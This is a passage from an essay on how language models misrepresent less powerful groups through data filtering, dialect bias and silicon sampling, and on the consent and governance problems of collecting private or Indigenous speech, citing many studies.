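| Splitting | Software cuts the text into words and fragments | No text, but some languages end up in many small pieces |
| Weighting | Developers decide how often to use each source in pretraining | The influence of sources they use sparingly |
| Post-training | Developers adjust how the model answers | Ways of talking that score badly |

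The way software splits text into pieces mostly affects how much the text costs to process. Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, compared sentences with the same meaning and found that Arabic needed between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many pieces as English, depending on the software.

The weight a source is given in training can matter more than the amount of text it contains. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, pages linked from Reddit made up about 4 per cent of the text collected but 22 per cent of the text used in training. A driver's post on a page not linked from Reddit therefore had much less weight per word than text on a linked page.

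In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores candidate answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were about 4 per cent less accurate with African American Language, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and steered conversations towards mainstream white English. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight non-standard varieties of English. The models' replies dropped more than 84 per cent of each variety's features, and native speakers found the replies more condescending than replies to standard English. But in another study the paper cites, speakers of African American Language preferred chatbots that used the mainstream variety.

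### Three ways to get a group wrong

A model can give a wrong account of what drivers think of the company for several reasons. The training text may include nothing the drivers said, only what other people wrote about them. It may include only their public transcript, such as polite messages to the company's help desk. Or it may include their hidden transcript, but the model misinterprets it, for example by treating a bitter joke as praise.

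These failures need different remedies. If the speech is missing from the training data, looser filters might help, but adding many more help-desk messages would not make up for missing private talk. If the speech is in the data but the model misinterprets it, developers need to supply the context or improve the model.

### A word list and a dialect

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured what one filter removed from C4, a corpus of 365 million web pages that Google researchers had made from an April 2019 crawl. The Google researchers had discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions.

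Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate the dialect of each page. The list removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Much of the removed text was harmless. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31 per cent were in mainly sexual categories, and other categories covered medicine, law and politics.

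Deas and colleagues later examined C4 along with other corpora, and their counts imply a similar loss of 37 per cent. The list was not the main reason for the dialect's scarcity, since African American Language accounted for only 0.11 per cent of the pages before the list was applied and 0.07 per cent afterwards. Its share was between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent in most of the corpora they examined. Black people make up about 14 per cent of the US population, though many of them don't speak the dialect or don't write it online.

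Even these small figures are probably too high, because the software often mislabels other text as the dialect. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read texts that the software had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in only 23 per cent of the texts that the software had rated at least 90 per cent likely to be in it. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

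The readers thought 51 per cent of the texts that did contain such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some came from companies' social media accounts, including one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12 per cent of the pages the software had identified also shared long strings of words with rap lyrics. A model trained on C4 could therefore learn the dialect partly from advertising copy and songs, much as white readers once learned it from the Uncle Remus stories.

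Both studies can detect missing speech, and the one by Deas and colleagues can also detect imitations of it. Neither can show whether the genuine text is guarded or frank, because a text's dialect doesn't indicate how candid its writer was.

Some researchers have looked for text closer to talk among equals. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) used Reddit threads where only Black users and other users of colour may post, as well as transcripts of ten focus groups about grief in Harlem. Anyone can read the threads, but their writers know who is likely to reply.

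### Models in place of survey participants

Some social scientists use language models as cheap substitutes for survey participants, a practice called silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model and ask it to answer as that person would. If this works for people with little power, the models must have learned something about their opinions.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four 2023 models, including GPT-4, with answers from 3,200 participants. It covered 16 American groups, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, and disability. Members of each group answered open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today, and other participants answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then measured whether the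 models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

The comparison used six measures of similarity for each of the four models, with one question about life in the group and two about politics. The table shows, for three of the groups, how often a model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations.

| Group the model spoke for | Life in the group | Politics |
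|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

When GPT-4 gave an opinion on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to clearly see the crowds at the border. A sighted person might well imagine that someone with impaired vision thinks about immigration this way.

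Wang and colleagues explain that online text seldom states the author's identity, and that text naming a group may well have been written by an outsider. For example, white people rarely write about being white, but other people do. This fits their finding that the model's answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants when they gave it a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", presumably because names often appear next to what people wrote themselves.

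However, the result for white people means the study is not simply evidence that models represent powerless groups poorly. Models represent a group poorly if outsiders write most of the text that names it, and this can happen to a dominant group too.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's on almost every measure, for every group, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. On questions with five possible positions, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only about three. The models often described non-binary people as suffering in the same way when others ignored their pronouns, whereas one participant wrote that he used both "he" and "they". Raising the setting that controls randomness made GPT-4's answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's.

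Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. That can't be the whole explanation. If 70 per cent of people say yes and 30 per cent say no, a model in pretraining scores best by giving the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so perfect pretraining would preserve the minority view. Post-training seems a more likely cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that post-trained models could state how a set of answers should be distributed but did not reproduce that distribution when they gave answers one at a time. A researcher who wants to know how divided a group is should therefore ask the model for percentages instead of having it simulate a hundred members and counting their answers.

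This study can detect a mismatch between a model and a group, but it can't show whether the group's speech was absent from the training text or the model misread it. It also can't detect a model that has learned only the public transcript. The participants typed their answers without an interviewer, which may have made them franker, but they were still writing for researchers who paid them.

### Whose opinions models predict well

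Other studies are more encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reviews the best-known one, in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real survey respondents. The model's answers closely matched the respondents', both in their spread and in how answers to different questions correlated. But the biographies often gave the person's party and ideology, which makes a vote fairly easy to guess. The review also describes a later study in which a model matched public opinion well on many questions and worst on sensitive ones, where its answers shifted towards what is socially acceptable.

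Neither result shows that models predict minority or low-income opinion well, and a model can match a whole population closely while matching a small group within it poorly. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research from Singapore in which simulated answers were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Most Singaporeans are Chinese, but Christians are a comparatively well-educated minority there, so how much a group's members write may matter more than the group's size.

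A model also seems to reproduce a country's values more accurately when there is more text online in its language. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey as a citizen of each country would, for 21 combinations of country and language. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text online as for those with the most. The share of websites in a language accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

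The study's definition of an error makes its exact figures doubtful. It counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that average. If the average was 2 on a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 was an error, but if the average was 8, an answer of 5 was not. The error rate depends partly on which end of the scale a country's people favour. The study also compares national averages, so it does not test whether GPT-4o is better at predicting the opinions of a Nigerian landlord or those of his tenant.

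### Judging people by their dialect

A model trained on plenty of a group's speech could still misjudge the people who speak that way. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested this by adapting the matched guise technique, in which people listen to speech in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and tweets in standard English, many of them with the same meaning. They then measured how strongly the models associated various adjectives with the writer:

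association = log P(adjective | dialect text) − log P(adjective | standard text)

GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". In imaginary trials where a single text was the only evidence, the models tested convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English.

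Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human ratings. GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with much more flattering adjectives when the prompt named them, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative as GPT-3's. The researchers describe this as teaching models to conceal racism. The results look a little like a public and a hidden transcript, but a model could produce them without hiding anything. Raters can easily spot an insult to Black people and mark it down, but few would think to check how a model responds to dialect.

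*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that the problem persisted in newer models. Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts with the same content. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered yes when the text was in African American English.

| Question | Difference, in percentage points | Models that agreed on the direction |
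|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

In a separate test, the same models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to audit. The result for professional tone may partly reflect a convention about formal writing that many speakers of the dialect know and follow at work, but this doesn't explain why the same message should seem angrier in the dialect.

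The result for anger matters most for the study of hidden transcripts. A researcher who used one of these models to sort drivers' posts might conclude that Black drivers were angrier than white drivers about the same fare cut, when the two groups had only worded the same complaint differently. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* mentions a similar problem with interviews, where models' errors in sorting answers varied with the speaker's education, gender and refugee status.

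Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate versions of tweets in two dialects for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects grew when a model rated both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference rose by about half. Labeling each tweet's dialect usually widened the gap in these side-by-side ratings. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding, but they labeled individual tweets, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general.

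Training Llama 3.1 to give both versions the same score helped with some traits and made others worse.

The evidence for other dialects is weaker. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared standard American English with African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and standard Nigerian English in ten models, using adjectives that matter to landlords, neighbours and flatmates. In the landlord test, Pidgin raised the average association with negative adjectives by 0.18, which makes them about 20 per cent more likely. The association with "corrupt" rose much more. Standard Nigerian English made negative adjectives less likely, so the models were not simply reacting to signs that the writer was Nigerian.

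The overall effects were only modestly larger than those Abdullah and Orji got by changing whether a person liked red or blue. Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely as descriptions of a flatmate, which doesn't seem to reflect a stereotype. A language model wrote the Pidgin sentences, though two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.

All these experiments can detect one kind of misreading, where a model rates speakers by how they word things. They don't test whether the model interprets the speaker's meaning correctly. A model could interpret a driver's complaint correctly and still rate him as rude.

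### A test that varies the interviewer

Survey answers are a poor standard for testing whether a model has learned only the public transcript. Many of the surveys that researchers compare with models' answers use interviewers, and *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) notes that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive subjects in an automated survey than when talking to another person.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) rewords prompts to counter models' tendency to give socially approved answers and to bring their answers closer to those of human respondents. But if the respondents also gave an interviewer the approved answer, a model that matches them perfectly reproduces their caution.

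No published study appears to have asked whether models can predict how answers change with the interviewer. Researchers could find out with a split-sample survey like the one in Memphis in 1942:

1. Assign Black and white interviewers at random to Black respondents, and record which interviewer each person had.
2. Ask a model what percentage of respondents would give each answer to a Black interviewer, and separately to a white one.
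3. Ask again without mentioning an interviewer.
4. Compare the predictions with the survey results for each kind of interviewer.

The last request to the model shows which audience it assumes by default. If *b* is the real percentage for Black interviewers, *w* the percentage for white interviewers and *m* the model's prediction when the prompt mentions neither, then

default = (*m* − *b*) / (*w* − *b*)

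The first row of this table gives the share of Black respondents in Detroit in 1968 who said they could trust most white people. The three models are invented. A value of 0 means the model gives the answer people gave Black interviewers, and 1 means it gives the answer they gave white interviewers.

| | Black interviewer | White interviewer | No interviewer mentioned | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
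| Survey | 7% | 35% | | |
| Model A | 30% | 32% | 31% | 0.86 |
| Model B | 10% | 33% | 30% | 0.82 |
| Model C | 10% | 33% | 12% | 0.18 |

An ordinary comparison with answers given to white interviewers would make A and B look equally good. But A has apparently learned only what people told white interviewers. B has learned that answers differ by audience, but it gives the guarded answer unless the prompt specifies the audience, so a better prompt could correct B's answers. C gives something close to the franker answer without such a prompt.

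The Detroit figures would make a poor test because a model may have memorised them from published articles, so new or unpublished results would be safer. The survey should also include questions whose answers depend little on the interviewer, such as those about bad housing, to catch a model that predicts a large gap everywhere. Reliably detecting a gap of ten percentage points takes about 400 respondents for each kind of interviewer, and more if a few interviewers conduct most of the interviews, because each may influence answers in their own way.

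A model that passed the test would have learned how people adjust what they say when talking to two kinds of stranger. Researchers could add a third group of respondents who type their answers with nobody present. To check the model's predictions of what the same people say to friends at home, they would have to record some of that talk.

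## What follows when hidden talk is collected

Recordings of what people say at home might help a language model represent them better, but the recordings could also reach an employer or the police. Both supporters and opponents of collecting such talk can point to real harm.

### Harm from missing speech

Myanmar is the gravest example of moderation that failed in a poorly supported language. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese in early 2015, although millions of people in the country used the site. Facebook's translation tool turned a post that used a slur for Muslims and called for killing them all into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, into Bangladesh. Facebook later admitted it had done too little to stop people from using the site to incite violence.

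In *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), 22 specialists described similar problems with Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One program that reduces Tamil words to their stems turned a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into a word for "sprout". In Kenya, people spreading hatred during the 2007–08 election used the Swahili word for "spots", but by 2022 they had switched to words from a popular song. A researcher who wanted to study the change could not get the posts from either period.

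Missing data is only part of the explanation. The specialists at technology companies said they could get posts easily, while university researchers could not, because platforms had restricted access. Shahid and colleagues also cite a report that Meta, Facebook's owner, spent 87 per cent of its misinformation budget on the United States, which had about 10 per cent of its users.

Speech recognition fails some speakers of well-recorded languages too. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. They measured the word error rate:

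error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

The average was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white ones. A gap remained when both groups said the same phrases, so pronunciation mattered as well as grammar. The tests date from 2019, and newer systems are probably better.

Chatbots also give worse replies to some dialects. Smith and colleagues describe a test of eight non-standard Englishes in which native speakers rated the replies 10 per cent worse for comprehension and 22 per cent worse for demeaning content than replies to standard English.

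These are good reasons to collect more speech, but most of it doesn't have to be hidden talk. Developers can train a speech recogniser on Black Americans' pronunciation using interviews about their childhoods. Facebook's moderators in Myanmar needed to understand what people were posting openly about the Rohingya, not what the Rohingya said at home. Private talk would mainly help with misunderstandings of what less powerful people value, and particular injuries are much harder to trace to those misunderstandings.

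### Private words in court

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker who had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer. The caption was "good morning" in Arabic, but Facebook had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". According to the newspaper *Haaretz*, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police released the man after a few hours. Training the translation system on more Arabic might have prevented the arrest, but it would also have helped the police to read other people's Arabic posts.

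Police can also misread writing even when they understand the words. Officers in New Jersey found notebooks of violent rap lyrics in a car that Vonte Skinner, a suspect in a 2005 shooting, had been driving. At his trial the prosecution read the jury thirteen pages of the lyrics, many written years before the shooting, and the jury convicted him of attempted murder. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court upheld a decision to overturn the conviction. Citing Bob Marley's "I Shot the Sheriff", the court observed that people don't assume a songwriter has done what his lyrics describe. It found that Skinner's lyrics had no specific connection to the crime and were likely to prejudice a jury.

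In an experiment, Adam Dunbar, Charis Kubrin and Nicholas Scurich (2016) gave people the same violent lyrics but told some that they came from a rap song and others that they came from a country song. People who thought they were reading rap found the lyrics more offensive and were more inclined to take them literally.

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project interviewed former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, including the IRA. Unlike Skinner, who never agreed to let anyone collect his notebooks, the interviewees agreed to be recorded, on the understanding that their interviews would stay closed until they died. In 2011 the British authorities, acting through the US Justice Department, demanded tapes that might concern the 1972 killing of Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten. American courts ordered the college to hand some over, and prosecutors in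 Belfast used them to charge Ivor Bell, a former IRA man.

In 2019 the judge refused to admit the tapes and directed the jury to acquit Bell. He thought the interviewer was biased and that the promise of secrecy had left speakers as free to lie and settle scores as to tell the truth.

Paramilitaries had power over their neighbours, and McConville's children had a strong claim to know who killed her, so this is not a simple case of the strong exposing the weak. But an archive's promise of confidentiality to tenants or undocumented workers would not bind a court either.

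### Speech taken for datasets

Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington collected YouTube videos in which transgender people documented the effects of hormone therapy, and used them to study whether face recognition still worked as their faces changed. Many had made the videos to encourage others in the same position. Some learned of the dataset only when *The Verge* reported on it in 2017. Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin, who later audited the project, found that the researchers had left the videos in an unprotected online folder.

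Speakers of Indigenous languages have similar complaints. Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, a distributor of audio Bibles. According to Pine (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, this apparently broke the provider's terms, and Meta released the systems without the speakers' knowledge or permission. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori (Chandran 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). In a post that Willison (2023) quotes in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, the Māori language project Papa Reo asked who had given OpenAI the right to build something from that data and release it openly.

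A Bible reading is public speech, so the objection here is to the loss of control. Training on private talk would add a risk of exposure. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) got GPT-2 to reproduce more than 600 passages of its training text word for word, including people's contact details and fragments of online chat. Smith and colleagues also warn that a model that imitates a dialect well could help outsiders pose as members of a community to watch it.

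The police and court cases are stronger evidence for refusal than the dataset cases. Skinner spent years in prison. The speakers in Meta's and OpenAI's recordings lost the chance to say no, but nobody has shown that they suffered anything comparable to his imprisonment.

### CARE, Te Hiku Media and a Cherokee archive

People who are recorded often have little legal say over the recording. Anderson, Hudson and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data*, explain that the legal owner of an Indigenous collection is usually whoever made it. In 1890, for example, Jesse Walter Fewkes, an amateur anthropologist, recorded Passamaquoddy people from Maine on wax cylinders. His name stayed attached to the recordings, while the catalogue had little information about what was on them. The cassette copies that the community received in the 1980s were too poor in quality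 to make out.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are the best-known attempt to change this. Open-data rules mostly concern how easily people can find and reuse data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) focuses instead on who benefits and who consented, and calls for records to state where data came from and any limits on its reuse. The Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes the principles as a minimum standard that also applies to old collections. Where a community has its own rules, those take precedence.

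Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster founded by tribes in New Zealand's far north, went further and wrote a licence for its language tools. In 2018 about 2,500 people read Māori phrases aloud for Te Hiku, producing more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition. Under the licence, which is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku looks after the tools for Māori instead of owning them in the usual sense. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains that opening the tools to everyone would mostly help people who already have the resources to exploit them.

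Anyone who wants to use the service must sign a binding agreement. Forbidden uses include surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori text or speech (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*).

The Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence (DAILP) publishes translated Cherokee letters, funeral notices and stories. Community members choose the documents, and staff point out anything that might be private or culturally sensitive. DAILP's *Culturally Sensitive Information* states that only the community members make the final decision to publish or omit such material. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), an article on the archive in *Written Communication*, argues that extracting data for language models now affects all digital archives.

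| Arrangement | Who decides | What it allows | Control once text is online |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Indigenous peoples, under local rules where these exist | Uses that benefit the people concerned and have their consent | None, unless an institution adopts the principles and enforces them |
| Te Hiku's licence | Te Hiku for its tools, and whoever submits a recording for that recording | Uses consistent with Māori customs, apart from the forbidden ones | Binds those who signed, but not somebody who copies Māori audio from another site |
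| DAILP | Cherokee community members | Reading and study of what they publish | Full control of what they withhold, and little over what they publish |

Te Hiku's arrangement is the easiest to enforce because users never receive the underlying recordings. They send audio to Te Hiku's service and get text back, so Te Hiku can cut off anyone who breaks the agreement. Access to a web page can't be controlled in this way. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should avoid, but *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a survey of cultural institutions, found that it does not currently stop bots from overwhelming collections. The institutions were reluctant to put their collections behind a login.

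Traditional Knowledge labels state a community's conditions for using its material. The Passamaquoddy have attached them to the 1890 recordings. Kukutai notes that the labels are not legally enforceable, though they help institutions that want to do the right thing. New Zealand also has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act does not recognise group privacy.

Governments could make website terms and robots.txt legally binding. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) objects that private website owners could then restrict speech at will, including the use of facts that nobody owns. A tribe could use such a law to protect its stories, but a landlord could just as easily use it to keep researchers away from his published accounts.

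Enforcement is harder still once developers have released a model. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a user called mmitchell proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without Māori and release it again. Even if OpenAI agreed, people who had downloaded the original could keep using it.

### Partial measures

Developers could teach a model that the written record is skewed without giving it the missing talk. They could label documents with their intended audience, or train the model on explanations of why petitions are polite. Suppose a model learned that tenants in the invented village made 300 of their 1,000 remarks in front of the landlord, that 10 per cent of those were critical, and that nobody had recorded the rest. It could then calculate that the critical share of all remarks was between 3 per cent, if no private remarks were critical, and 73 per cent, if all of them were. That range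 includes the true figure of 59 per cent, whereas counting only the recorded remarks would give 10 per cent.

The range reflects the uncertainty but is not very informative, and most users want an answer. A model that has learned to infer hidden resentment may therefore attribute grievances to tenants who were content. Some historians make the same mistake when they treat every polite petition as concealed anger.

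A more direct approach is to ask people what they value. Cherokee One Feather's *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (2026) reports on a survey in which respondents saw some benefits, such as more exposure to the language, but had greater concerns. Some thought AI would distort Cherokee or take control of it away from Cherokee people. But the most common written concern was the environmental harm from data centres, which a search of old letters for Cherokee values would not have found.

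People may be guarded with a surveyor too, but researchers can reduce the danger with a list experiment. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half see a sensitive statement as well. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.9, about 50 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, but the researchers cannot identify them, except for anyone who agrees with all four. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015. They estimated that about 80 per cent of people supported Vladimir Putin, only several percentage points below the share who said so when asked directly.

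Such a survey protects individuals but can still expose the group. An account of tithe evasion in Kedah, for example, would have exposed the villagers as a group even if it named none of them. Groups may therefore want a say in which questions researchers ask and who sees the answers.

Some communities already run their own collections. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. By early 2026, 77 translators had produced more than 12,000 English-Hula sentence pairs, which four reviewers check in a process led by elders. This gives the community more control than it would have over a scraped corpus, and the reviewers can catch mistakes that an outsider would miss.

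But if elders approve the text, young people may not submit what they say about elders. A corpus controlled by a group's leaders could become that group's public transcript, recording its grammar accurately but leaving out its internal disputes. Ride-hailing drivers and tenant farmers, by contrast, often have no recognised body to set terms for them. A union might set terms for the drivers, if they were also free to complain about the union.
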